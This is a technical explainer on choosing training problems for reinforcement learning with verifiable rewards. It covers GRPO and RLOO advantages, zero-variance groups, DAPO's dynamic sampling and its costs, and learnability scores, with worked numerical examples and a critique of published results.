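# Selecting training problems at the edge of a model's ability in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

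## Relative advantages and why uniform outcomes give no signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to the same problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. RLVR does not require a second model to predict which answers people prefer, as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method behind chat assistants, usually does. RLVR drew wide attention in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

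The choice of training problems matters a good deal because the most widely used algorithms learn from differences among a model's answers to the same problem. If the model gets a problem right every time, or wrong every time, there are no differences to learn from. Developers therefore discard such problems, filter their training sets by success rate, or favor problems with mixed outcomes. Researchers have to determine by experiment how much time this saves, whether it makes the final model any better, and what the model misses by not training on the other problems. Most published experiments use mathematics problems and models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so even a solid result may not carry over to other subjects or much larger models.

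### One problem, eight answers

A problem from the dataset that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, released with their training system will serve as the example. Real numbers x and y satisfy x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0, and the task is to find the smallest possible x. The equation describes a circle with centre (11, 8) and radius 6√2, so the answer is 11 − 6√2. A program compares whole numbers more reliably than expressions with roots in them, so the dataset's makers had a language model reword the question: if the answer has the form k − m√n, what is k + m + n? That gives 11 + 6 + 2 = 19. (The paper itself prints the unconverted answer as 11 − 2√6. This is a slip, but it happens to leave the sum at 19, and the program checks nothing except the 19.)

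The problem and its reference answer together form a *prompt*. Suppose the model works through the problem eight times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and reaches 19 once and some other number seven times. Each complete answer, including the reasoning, is a *rollout*, and the eight rollouts make up a *group* of size G = 8. The *verifier* is the program that extracts the final number from each rollout, compares it with the reference answer, 19, and returns a reward, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

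Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguishes three kinds of verifier: those that match an output against a known answer, those that run generated code against tests, and those that check constraints on the output, such as its format. In all three, the reward depends on a rule or a test rather than a learned model of human preferences. Mroueh also counts rewards as verifiable when a language model judges correctness because no reference answer exists.

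The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that the current model's rollout on a prompt earns the reward. It depends on both the model and the prompt, so it shifts as training changes the model. We can't observe p directly, but we can estimate it from a sample of rollouts. If one rollout in eight is correct, the *measured pass rate* is 0.125, which is a rough estimate of p.

### From rewards to relative advantages

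The algorithm in most of this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek introduced it for an earlier mathematics model, in order, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) puts it, to reduce the cost of training. The saving comes from leaving out a second network, the critic, which older algorithms train alongside the language model to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group instead. The *relative advantage* of rollout i is

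Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8), or about 0.331. The correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 = +2.65, and each of the seven incorrect ones gets −0.125 / 0.331 = −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they must. These values use the standard deviation that divides by G, as does the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024). Dividing by G − 1 instead gives +2.47 and −0.35, so the estimate depends partly on the convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. *DAPO* uses rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but this doesn't change the advantages, because the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation both double.

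The advantage Aᵢ then scales the update to the model's parameters. A language model generates text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and for each token there is a direction of change in the parameters that makes it more probable in that position. The algorithm moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to Aᵢ, or in the opposite direction if Aᵢ is negative. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so when a correct rollout includes an unproductive line of reasoning that is later abandoned, the update reinforces that part too.

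Two more factors multiply the advantage. The first is the ratio of the token's probability under the model being updated to its probability under the slightly older model that generated the rollout. The second is a clipping rule, which sets the gradient to zero once that ratio has moved too far in the favoured direction, for instance above 1.2 for a rollout with a positive advantage. If the advantage is zero, the product is zero regardless of these factors.

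Subtracting the mean makes the gradient estimates less noisy than multiplying by the raw reward, as the much older REINFORCE algorithm does. Wang and colleagues give the standard argument that subtracting any number that does not depend on the answer in question leaves the average gradient unchanged, and that a well-chosen number, called the *baseline*, makes individual estimates much less noisy. Older algorithms get this baseline from a critic, while GRPO uses the group mean.

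Strictly, the group mean does depend on the rollout in question, since that rollout's own reward is part of it. A method called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which predates GRPO, avoids this by comparing each rollout with the mean of the other G − 1, and it does not divide by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean reward of the other G − 1 rollouts

In the example the correct rollout gets 1 − 0 = +1, and each incorrect one gets 0 − 1/7 = −0.14. Some algebra shows that this equals the plain deviation from the group mean multiplied by G/(G − 1), here 8/7. Leaving one out is therefore a minor adjustment. The division by the standard deviation is what really separates the two methods, as the values for a group of eight make plain:

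| Correct rollouts out of 8 | GRPO advantage (correct / incorrect) | RLOO advantage (correct / incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.57 / −0.57 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.14 / −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

Both methods give the rarer outcome the larger advantage, and the effect is stronger in GRPO. In a group of eight rollouts, the advantage of a lone success is 2.65 times that of a success when there are four, compared with 1.75 times in RLOO. For a large group, where the measured pass rate is close to the true pass rate p, Mroueh gives the GRPO advantage as √((1−p)/p) for a correct rollout and −√(p/(1−p)) for an incorrect one. At p = 0.99, a failure has an advantage of almost −10 and a success only +0.1.

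According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of the open model OLMo 3 dropped the standard deviation from their version of GRPO to avoid inflating the advantages on questions that are too easy or too hard. This changes how much weight a nearly uniform group gets, but a completely uniform group has zero advantage under either formula.

### When all eight outcomes agree

If all eight rollouts reach 19, the mean reward is 1, and if none does, the mean is 0. In both cases every rollout's deviation from the mean is zero. RLOO only subtracts, so its advantages are zero. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is zero too, so the formula becomes 0/0. Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* both do, which makes the advantage zero. Others set the advantage to zero by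 rule, a convention that *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces to standard GRPO implementations.

A group whose rollouts all receive the same reward is a *zero-variance group*. Generating these rollouts takes as much compute as generating any others of the same length, but their correctness rewards produce no change in the model.

How often this happens follows from p and G alone. The rollouts in a group are independent draws from the same model, so the chance that all G are correct is p multiplied by itself G times, and the chance that all are incorrect is (1−p) multiplied by itself G times. Both cannot happen at once, so the chances add:

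P(zero-variance group) = pᴳ + (1−p)ᴳ

The formula is an approximation in asynchronous systems that change the weights during rollouts. It is symmetric, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 produces uniform groups as often as one with a pass rate of 0.9.

| Pass rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 10% | 1% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
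| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Uniform groups are rare across a wide middle range of pass rates, even with eight rollouts. They quickly become common as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1, where avoiding them takes many more rollouts. If the model solves a prompt once in a hundred attempts, the group is uniform 85% of the time at G = 16 and 53% of the time at G = 64. A mixed group becomes more likely than a uniform one only at 69 rollouts.

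The table also shows why one should not infer too much from a single uniform group. An all-correct group looks the same in the training log whether the model always solves the prompt (p = 1) or only usually does. At p = 0.9, 43% of groups of eight contain no failure and so produce a zero update, but the rest contain at least one, and the RLOO update averaged over many groups still points in the direction that raises p. At p = 1 the update is always zero, which is correct because no change to the model could make it succeed more often on that prompt.

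Eight correct answers out of eight is weak evidence that the model always solves a prompt, because a prompt with a pass rate as low as 0.69 produces that result about 5% of the time.

Uniform failure is ambiguous in the same way. Eight wrong answers may come from a prompt with p = 0.1, in which case a success will probably appear within the next few visits, or from a prompt the model cannot solve. The gradient is zero at p = 0, just as it is at p = 1, but at p = 0 the model has the most room to improve, and sampling produces no successful rollout to reinforce.

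### The growing share of all-correct prompts

The problem gets worse as the model improves, because pass rates on the training prompts rise and more of the prompts move into the range where uniform groups are common. *DAPO* reports this for Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model trained on mathematics problems with 512 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. The share of prompts on which all rollouts were correct kept increasing during training.

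Some of that growth can occur without the model fully mastering any prompt. At G = 16, a prompt whose pass rate rises from 0.75 to 0.9 goes from 1% uniform groups to 19%, and at 0.99 it reaches 85%. The curve of all-correct prompts therefore probably overstates how many prompts are no longer useful for training. It does accurately count the prompts that contribute nothing *at that step*, which is the number that matters for batch size.

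The nominal batch in this set-up is 512 prompts, or 8,192 rollouts. Suppose, for illustration, that half the groups are uniform. The developers still generate all 8,192 rollouts, but 4,096 of them have no effect through the correctness reward. If the algorithm averages over all 512 prompts, the 256 zeros shrink the useful part of the gradient by half. The random error shrinks by only about 29%, because there are fewer independent errors to partly cancel one another. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 29% lower than it would be with 512 mixed groups.

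*DAPO* notes that uniform groups make the gradient smaller and more sensitive to noise. The noise is probably the more serious problem. *DAPO* uses the AdamW optimiser, which adjusts each parameter's step for the recent size of its gradients, so if the whole gradient is smaller by the same factor for a long stretch, the steps should be roughly as long as before. This adjustment does not remove the noise. *DAPO* therefore uses dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups and draws more prompts until the batch is full.

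The average pass rate on the training set is a poor guide to how far the batch has shrunk. Liu and colleagues define a more direct measure, the fraction of prompts whose rewards vary within the group. Suppose two sets of prompts both have an average pass rate of 0.5. If every prompt in the first set has p = 0.5, more than 99% of the groups are mixed at G = 8. If half the prompts in the second set have p = 0.99 and half have p = 0.01, only about 8% are. For a reward of 0 or 1, the spread within a group depends on each prompt's variance p(1−p), which can't be recovered from the average pass rate.

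### Uniform groups that still change the model

So far, the update has depended only on a correctness reward that the algorithm compares within each group. Many training setups include other influences on the update, so a group of eight rollouts that are all correct or all incorrect can still change the parameters.

The original GRPO objective already has such a term. It includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. In the gradient that Wang and colleagues derive, the penalty sits beside the advantage and adds to it:

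weight on a token = (clipping switch × probability ratio × Aᵢ) + β × (reference probability / current probability − 1)

When Aᵢ is zero, only the second part remains. With β = 0.04, a token to which the reference gives probability 0.6 and the current model 0.9 receives a weight of about −0.013, which pushes the model back towards the reference. This push is tiny compared with an advantage of 2.65 or even 0.38, but no advantage offsets it in a uniform group. Training on a prompt the model has mastered will therefore, on average, move the model slightly back towards what it was before training. The effect does not arise in *DAPO*, which removes the KL term on the grounds that a model that learns long reasoning is likely to end up far from where it began. OLMo 3 and Mistral's reasoning model, Magistral, also omit the term.

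An entropy bonus works similarly. It favours spreading probability over more tokens, which keeps the model from settling too early on one way of answering. It depends on the model's probabilities, not the reward, so it applies to both uniform and mixed groups. Wang and colleagues report that the developers of Qwen 3 used entropy regularisation in their reasoning stage to keep entropy stable or rising steadily.

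Rewards for things other than correctness also enter the advantage, so a group of answers that are all correct can still give a signal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for instance, trained on a reward for accuracy combined with one for putting its reasoning inside the right tags. If eight answers are correct but one lacks the tags, their rewards differ. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can greatly enlarge such a difference. The length penalty in *DAPO*, for example, is zero up to 16,384 tokens and falls linearly to −1 at 20,480. If eight rollouts are all correct and one runs to 18,432 tokens, its reward is 0.5 while the other seven have 1. Its advantage is −2.65, and theirs is +0.38.

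These are the same numbers as for one wrong answer among seven right ones. A penalty of 0.01 would also have produced them, apart from the effect of the stabilising constant, because dividing by the standard deviation removes all information about the size of the difference. With plain subtraction, the long answer would get −0.44, while a wrong answer would get −1.75 if right and wrong answers were rewarded 1 and −1. So in a group that is uniform in correctness, a minor preference about style or length can determine the whole update. *DAPO* avoids this because its filter counts correct answers rather than total reward, so it would discard such a group before computing advantages.

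Partial credit can also be used deliberately to break up a uniform group. Liu and colleagues split hard problems into sub-questions with checkable answers and have the model answer those on the way to the main one. A rollout that gets the first two of four sub-questions right and then goes wrong earns 0.25, where the ordinary verifier would give 0. Eight rollouts that all miss the final answer can therefore receive different rewards.

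The remaining exceptions come from using a different baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is derived from, compares each answer's reward with a critic's prediction instead of with the rewards of the other answers. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.7 on our circle problem and all eight rollouts are correct, each gets an advantage of roughly +0.3 and the update reinforces all eight. The critic's prediction also changes as the answer is generated, so tokens within one rollout can get different advantages. A well-trained critic will predict close to 1 on a prompt the model always solves, so the signal fades there too. The critic therefore helps mostly on prompts with a success rate like p = 0.9, where an all-correct group still scores slightly above the prediction. PPO requires training a second network and keeping it in memory, which GRPO was designed to avoid.

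A baseline over the whole batch has a similar effect without the extra network. In Absolute Zero, a system that Wang and colleagues describe, one model both invents programming tasks and solves them. Each prompt gets a single rollout in the update step, so there is no group to compare within. The algorithm instead subtracts the mean reward of all rollouts in the batch with the same task type and role, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. If that mean is 0.4, a correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.22 and an incorrect one about −0.82, regardless of how well the model usually does on that prompt.

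It is doubtful how much of this signal is useful. A batch-wide baseline mixes the quality of an answer with the difficulty of its prompt, so a correct answer to an easy problem is strongly reinforced largely because the rest of the batch was harder. On a prompt with p = 1, these updates are noise at any single step and cancel out on average, because every answer the model could give is correct and reinforcing one makes others less likely. The gradient is no longer zero, but it teaches the model no more about being correct on such a prompt than a zero gradient would.

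A uniform group can receive nonzero advantages only if the batch supplies the baseline as well as the scale. Magistral first subtracts the group mean, as in GRPO, then standardises the results across a minibatch. After the first step, a uniform group of eight has eight zeros. If the minibatch contains only whole groups, its mean is also zero, so standardising leaves those zeros unchanged.

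## Dynamic sampling: discarding uniform groups and refilling the batch

*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling in March 2025 to address uniform groups. The procedure keeps the number of useful groups per update constant, but it requires extra rollouts and doesn't recover any signal from the groups it discards.

### Filling the batch

With *DAPO*'s settings of 512 prompts and 16 rollouts each, one training step goes as follows:

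1. Draw a batch of prompts from the dataset.
2. Generate 16 rollouts for each prompt with the current model.
3. Run the verifier on every rollout.
4. Discard each group whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect, and put the others in a buffer.
5. If the buffer holds fewer than 512 groups, go back to step 1.
6. Compute the relative advantages within each group in the buffer, and update the model.

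The model does not change while steps 1 to 5 repeat, so all 512 groups come from the same weights. In step 6, *DAPO* splits the 8,192 rollouts into 16 mini-batches and takes a gradient step on each.

The filter discards a group's rollouts but keeps the problem in the dataset. If the model solves the circle problem one time in eight on average, all 16 rollouts in a group will be wrong about 12% of the time. After discarding such a group, the algorithm can still sample the problem again later, with new rollouts from a model that may have improved.

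The released code works in larger blocks, according to the 2025 *Recipe* for verl, the open-source training library that *DAPO* builds on. The code generates groups for 1,536 prompts at a time, three times what the batch needs, and starts another block only if it has fewer than 512 mixed groups. If it has more than 512, it keeps the first 512 and discards the surplus, although those groups are usable. If ten blocks don't fill the batch, training stops with an error and an instruction to check the data. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* gives the same multiplier of three and limit of ten for NVIDIA's own library.

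Discarding uniform groups *without* replacing them is a much weaker measure. It saves only the computation of the update, because the rollouts have already been generated. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) reports that in one GRPO run on mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model, 72.9% of the time went to generation, 12.7% to training the model, and 5.5% to replaying the rollouts through the model that had produced them. If half the groups in such a run were uniform, skipping them after generation would save about 9% of the time. The effect on the gradient depends on the divisor. Dividing the sum by the original 512 groups gives exactly the gradient of an unfiltered batch. Dividing by the number of groups that remain gives a gradient as large, on average, as that of a refilled batch, but noisier because it uses fewer groups.

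Some systems do not always refill the whole batch. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, generates groups for 12 candidate prompts per place in the batch in a single round. It fills as many places as it can with mixed groups and leaves the rest empty.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes dynamic sampling differently, as generating rollouts for *the same prompt* until there is at least one success and one failure. This takes 1/(p(1−p)) − 1 rollouts on average, or about 10 at p = 0.1. The formula does not give the number of rollouts *DAPO* needs, because *DAPO* gives each prompt 16 attempts and then moves on to other prompts. Continuing to sample the same prompt also keeps hard problems in the batch, many of which *DAPO* would drop.

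### The effect on the gradient

It might seem that training only on mixed groups must push the model somewhere different from training on everything. In expectation it does not. Let g be the gradient from one group, which is random because the prompt and its rollouts are, and let q be the share of groups that are mixed. An ordinary batch averages over all its groups, and the uniform ones contribute zero. Writing E for the average over many draws,

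E[g] = q × E[g | mixed] + (1 − q) × 0

A refilled batch averages over mixed groups only, so its expected gradient is

E[g | mixed] = E[g] / q

This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by 1/q. It has the same direction, and if 40% of groups are mixed, it is 2.5 times as long. *DivOPD* (2026) proves the same identity for on-policy distillation, where a model generates text and a teacher model supplies the training signal. Dropping the rows of data with zero gradient there makes the expected gradient larger without changing its direction.

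Refilling the batch mainly reduces noise, since AdamW largely cancels the increase in gradient length. If 40% of groups are mixed, an ordinary batch of 512 groups contains about 205 that carry any signal. A refilled batch contains 512, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of about √2.5, or 1.6.

But it took 1,280 groups to find those 512. An ordinary GRPO batch of 1,280 prompts would also contain about 512 mixed groups, and its gradient would be the same up to a constant factor. Dynamic sampling therefore provides no more information per rollout than GRPO with a larger batch. Its advantage is that it adjusts the batch size automatically. As the share of uniform groups grows during training, the system samples more prompts per update, so a shortage of mixed groups doesn't make the gradient noisier.

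*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes the common criticism that dynamic sampling biases training toward a narrow band of mid-difficulty problems, but this bias comes from giving every prompt the same small number of rollouts. With 16 rollouts, a prompt with p = 0.5 practically always enters the filtered batch, while one with p = 0.01 enters about 15% of the time. GRPO without a filter also learns nothing about correctness from the other 85% of visits to the harder prompt, so filtering only makes an existing bias visible in the contents of the batch.

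Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, conclude that under dynamic sampling a model learns from hard prompts by avoiding the errors it has made instead of building on its rare successes, which seems to contradict the derivation. They prove that, for a given prompt, dynamic sampling multiplies the average advantage of a correct rollout by 1/(1 − pᴳ⁻¹) and that of an incorrect one by 1/(1 − (1−p)ᴳ⁻¹). With p = 0.1 and G = 8, the factors are 1.00 and 1.92.

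The formulas are right, but I don't think the inference follows.

These advantages are averages per correct rollout and per incorrect rollout, and filtering also changes the share of each kind. In this example, 43% of the groups are all wrong. Discarding them raises the share of correct rollouts from 10% to 17.6% and lowers the share of incorrect ones from 90% to 82.4%. The total push from each kind is its share times its average advantage, and both totals grow by a factor of 1.76, which is 1/q for this prompt. Filtering doesn't change the advantages within each surviving group, which still sum to zero.

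As a remedy, Gan and colleagues double the advantage of correct rollouts when a prompt's measured pass rate is below 0.5. In their experiments with 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models, this beat *DAPO* by about five points or more on average across seven mathematics benchmarks. Favoring rare successes may well help, but not because it corrects a tilt that dynamic sampling introduced.

The derivation assumes that prompts are drawn independently, that uniform groups contribute zero, and that the loss is averaged within each group before it is averaged across groups. A shuffled dataset is close enough to independent draws. A KL penalty violates the second assumption because it also acts on uniform groups. Filtering enlarges the advantage part of the gradient by a factor of 1/q, while the penalty, averaged over the remaining groups, stays roughly the same size. At q = 0.4, this is roughly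 like cutting the penalty's coefficient β to 40% of its value. *DAPO* has no KL term, but its length penalty violates the same assumption in some of the groups that *DAPO* discards.

Token-level averaging is a subtler case because *DAPO*'s printed objective differs from the released code. The printed objective divides the loss for each prompt by the number of tokens in that prompt's group, so each group has its own average and the derivation holds. The code that verl documents divides by the number of tokens in the whole mini-batch, so uniform groups add nothing to the sum but enlarge the divisor. Suppose 40% of groups are mixed, with rollouts that average 10,000 tokens, and rollouts in the uniform groups average 6,000. Mixed groups then account for 4,000 of every 7,600 tokens generated, so removing the uniform groups enlarges the gradient by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.5. The gradient's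 direction stays the same in a large batch because every token shares one divisor, but the result is only approximate in a small mini-batch, where the sum and the divisor vary together.

### Cost in rollouts and in time

Each accepted group requires 1/q generated groups on average. At 40% mixed that is 2.5, so a full batch takes 20,480 rollouts instead of 8,192. Generating in blocks adds to this:

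| Share of groups that are mixed | Prompts needed for 512 mixed groups | Prompts generated in blocks of 1,536 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 640 | 1,536 |
| 40% | 1,280 | 1,536 |
| 30% | 1,707 | 3,072 |
| 10% | 5,120 | 6,144 |

The cost of verl's default setting doubles as soon as the mixed share falls below a third.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated the share of uniform groups using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with 64 rollouts each from Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated that 44% of groups would be uniform at G = 8 and 32% at G = 16, so dynamic sampling would have to generate about 1.8 or 1.5 groups, respectively, for each one it accepts. These shares are for a fixed model, and the uniform share rises with training. Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter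 in place of a language model. Dynamic sampling raised success on the hardest quarter of prompts fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as many groups.

*DAPO* argues that the extra rollouts need not slow training much if generation is synchronous, because the longest rollouts dominate the generation time. A synchronous system waits for every rollout in a batch to finish before it updates the model. Most rollouts finish early and leave processors idle. In *Olmo 3* (2025), rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of 32,000, so waiting for full-length answers would have wasted up to 54% of the compute.

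The reply is partly right. Extra rollouts add little time while they fit into idle capacity, but beyond that they lengthen generation in proportion to their number. Suppose a generation phase takes ten minutes, and the processors are full for four of them and mostly idle for the other six while stragglers finish. Tripling the number of rollouts would stretch the busy part to about twelve minutes and leave the wait at six, so the phase would take about 18 minutes, or 1.8 times as long. The argument also applies to only one round of generation. If the first block doesn't fill the batch, the second adds its own wait for stragglers.

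*MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains models to judge image quality, needed 1.866 times as many rollouts with dynamic sampling, and the time per epoch rose by about 39.5%, from 0.81 to 1.13 hours. Only 15.75% of the groups in its GRPO run were uniform, so 1.19 times as many rollouts should have been enough. Rounding up to whole blocks may explain the difference. The project went back to plain GRPO because the extra time was impractical, especially for larger models. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found that dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per step, and more when responses were longer.

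Asynchronous generation weakens *DAPO*'s reply because it removes the idle time. Each worker starts a new rollout as soon as it finishes one, and the trainer takes completed groups from a queue. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains a model on machine-learning engineering tasks, cut its mean step time from 97.0 to 50.8 minutes this way, though much of the waiting there was for slow code to run. Without idle time to absorb them, extra rollouts add nearly their full generation time. *Moebius* (2026) notes that when generation overlaps with training, generation is the bottleneck, and speeding it up gives an almost equal overall speed-up. The same should hold for a slowdown, so needing 2.5 times the rollouts could make each update take almost 2.5 times as long.

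Asynchronous systems can refill the batch with less waste. *Olmo 3* uses what it calls active sampling, which keeps feeding prompts into the queue until the batch has enough groups with a nonzero gradient, so it doesn't have to generate three times the batch in advance. *MiMo* (2025), the report on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a similar scheduler that reduced wasted samples to around 15%. The successor model's scheduler, described in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), also uses each prompt's past pass rates to decide whether to assign new prompts. All of these systems must still generate a uniform group in full before they can recognize it as uniform, a problem raised in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026). Avoiding this would require predicting the outcome beforehand.

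Filling a batch with groups in the order they arrive also affects the gradient. Short rollouts finish first, so the batch contains too many of them, and the draws are no longer independent of the answers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports this problem at the start of training and corrects for it by accounting for length when assembling batches. The imbalance does not always occur over a whole run. In two representative runs of *Frontis-MA1*, the number of steps on each task stayed within two of the median.

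### From 42 to 50 on AIME, and later tests

The best-known evidence for dynamic sampling is *DAPO*'s ablation on Qwen2.5-32B. Scores are averages over 32 attempts at AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Changing the clipping rule, the treatment of overlong answers and the averaging of the loss raised this to 42%, and then adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. *DAPO* also reports that training converged sooner with dynamic sampling, because needing fewer training steps saved more time than the extra generation took.

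Gan and colleagues cite the eight-point gain, the largest in the sequence, as showing that dynamic sampling contributes most to *DAPO*'s advantage over GRPO, but the experiment doesn't fully support that. It adds the components in only one order, so we don't know how much dynamic sampling would have helped plain GRPO, or how much of the gain depends on the earlier changes. The table also gives one score per configuration, with no spread across repeated runs. And each update with dynamic sampling uses more rollouts, which also complicates *DAPO*'s claim to have beaten DeepSeek's comparable model in half the training steps, because those steps are gradient updates. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* warns that such counts leave out the sampling steps, of which there may be, for example, five times as many.

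The reproduction runs that verl published later use the same base model and give a different split:

| Configuration | *DAPO* | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Without token-level loss or dynamic sampling | 41% | 44% |
| With token-level loss | 42% | 50% |
| With both | 50% | 52% |

Dynamic sampling accounts for eight of the nine points that the two changes add together in *DAPO*, but only two of the eight in verl's runs. Two points on AIME 2024 is a little over half a problem. The comparison isn't perfectly clean because verl's 44% run used different hardware and older software, but the 50% and 52% runs shared the same set-up. Verl's runs also aren't an independent test, since the two people who ran them are both listed as contributors to *DAPO*. I would give the two-point gain more weight than the eight-point gain, but I wouldn't give either much weight.

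Results from smaller experiments are mixed. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, with eight rollouts per group. Accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it. The best overall results came without dynamic sampling. Lian attributes this to the filter, which can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare. *DAPO*'s filter cannot do this, because it keeps or discards whole groups. Lian trained with verl, so the explanation is probably wrong. The measurement may still be valid, but it comes from a very small model on a narrow task.

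*MR-IQA-2* found a slight improvement after three epochs, with the average correlation with human quality ratings rising by 0.006 or 0.008 over training without it, depending on the measure. *Olmo 3* reports that active sampling made training significantly more stable and stopped the effective batch from shrinking. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends dynamic sampling as the one idea to take from *DAPO* for mathematics, though it acknowledges that this requires extra generation.

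These comparisons don't include a control with the same number of rollouts. If dynamic sampling generates 1,280 prompts to fill a batch of 512, it should be compared with plain GRPO using 1,280 prompts per update, or using 512 prompts and 2.5 times as many updates. According to the derivation, the larger GRPO batch should do about as well, apart from the extra compute needed to process the uniform groups. A gain over GRPO with 512 prompts per update could therefore come entirely from the extra rollouts.

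## Learnability as a measure of what a prompt can teach

Dynamic sampling puts every mixed group in the batch on the same terms, whether one of its 16 rollouts is correct or eight are. Many selection methods go further and rank the mixed prompts, on the theory that a model learns most from problems it solves about half the time. Their usual score is *learnability*, the variance of a prompt's reward under the current model. For a reward of 0 or 1,

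learnability = p(1−p)

The score is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. It changes slowly around the middle and quickly near the ends. It is 0.1875 at a pass rate of 0.25 or 0.75, 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9, and about 0.01 at 0.01 or 0.99. Twice the score is the probability that two rollouts on the same prompt receive different rewards, which is 50% at p = 0.5 and 18% at p = 0.1.

Learnability, despite its name, measures only how much a model's results on a prompt vary, not how much the model can learn from that prompt.

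### The origins of the score

The idea that learners gain most from tasks just beyond their reach is much older than language models. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term *zone of proximal development* for what a child cannot yet do alone but can do with help. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites this tradition to motivate training on problems of intermediate difficulty. The analogy is loose, because a model in ordinary RLVR has no teacher and must produce a correct rollout by itself before it can learn from one.

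Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, take their definition of learnability from three earlier works on reinforcement learning. Florensa and colleagues (2018) studied how to generate goals automatically for a learning agent. Tzannetos and colleagues (2023) proposed a "proximal curriculum" and showed that choosing the most learnable tasks maximizes the expected improvement of an agent trained with REINFORCE. Foster and colleagues note that this result requires a very simplified setting and strong assumptions. Rutherford and colleagues (2024) applied the learnability score to simulated robotics tasks, training on a mix of highly learnable and random levels.

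LILO treats each question in a dataset as one of these levels and trains a language model on the questions with the highest measured learnability. It also includes a theorem meant to explain why this should work, which is easier to follow after seeing how p(1−p) enters the update.

### Where p(1−p) enters the update

If k of a group's G rollouts are correct, the mean reward is k/G. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each correct rollout has an advantage of (G−k)/G and each incorrect one has −k/G.

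The update adds up the rollouts' log-probability gradients (the directions of parameter change that make each one more likely), weighted by their advantages. Let g₊ be the mean of these gradients over the correct rollouts and g₋ the mean over the incorrect ones. The k correct rollouts contribute k × (G−k)/G × g₊, and the G−k incorrect ones contribute −(G−k) × k/G × g₋. Both terms have the same multiplier, so

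update = k(G−k)/G × (g₊ − g₋)

Dividing the multiplier by G gives the average per rollout, (k/G)(1 − k/G), which is the learnability calculated from the group's measured pass rate. RLOO's extra factor of G/(G−1) is the usual correction for estimating a variance from a small sample.

GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the measured learnability. One square root cancels and the other remains, so GRPO's multiplier still peaks at an even split, but less sharply:

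| Correct rollouts out of 8 | k(G−k)/G | Multiplier relative to an even split | The same with GRPO's division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.875 | 44% | 66% |
| 2 or 6 | 1.5 | 75% | 87% |
| 3 or 5 | 1.875 | 94% | 97% |
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

These formulas hold for the first gradient step after generation, before the probability ratios move away from 1 and clipping begins to matter. They also require that every rollout has equal weight, regardless of length.

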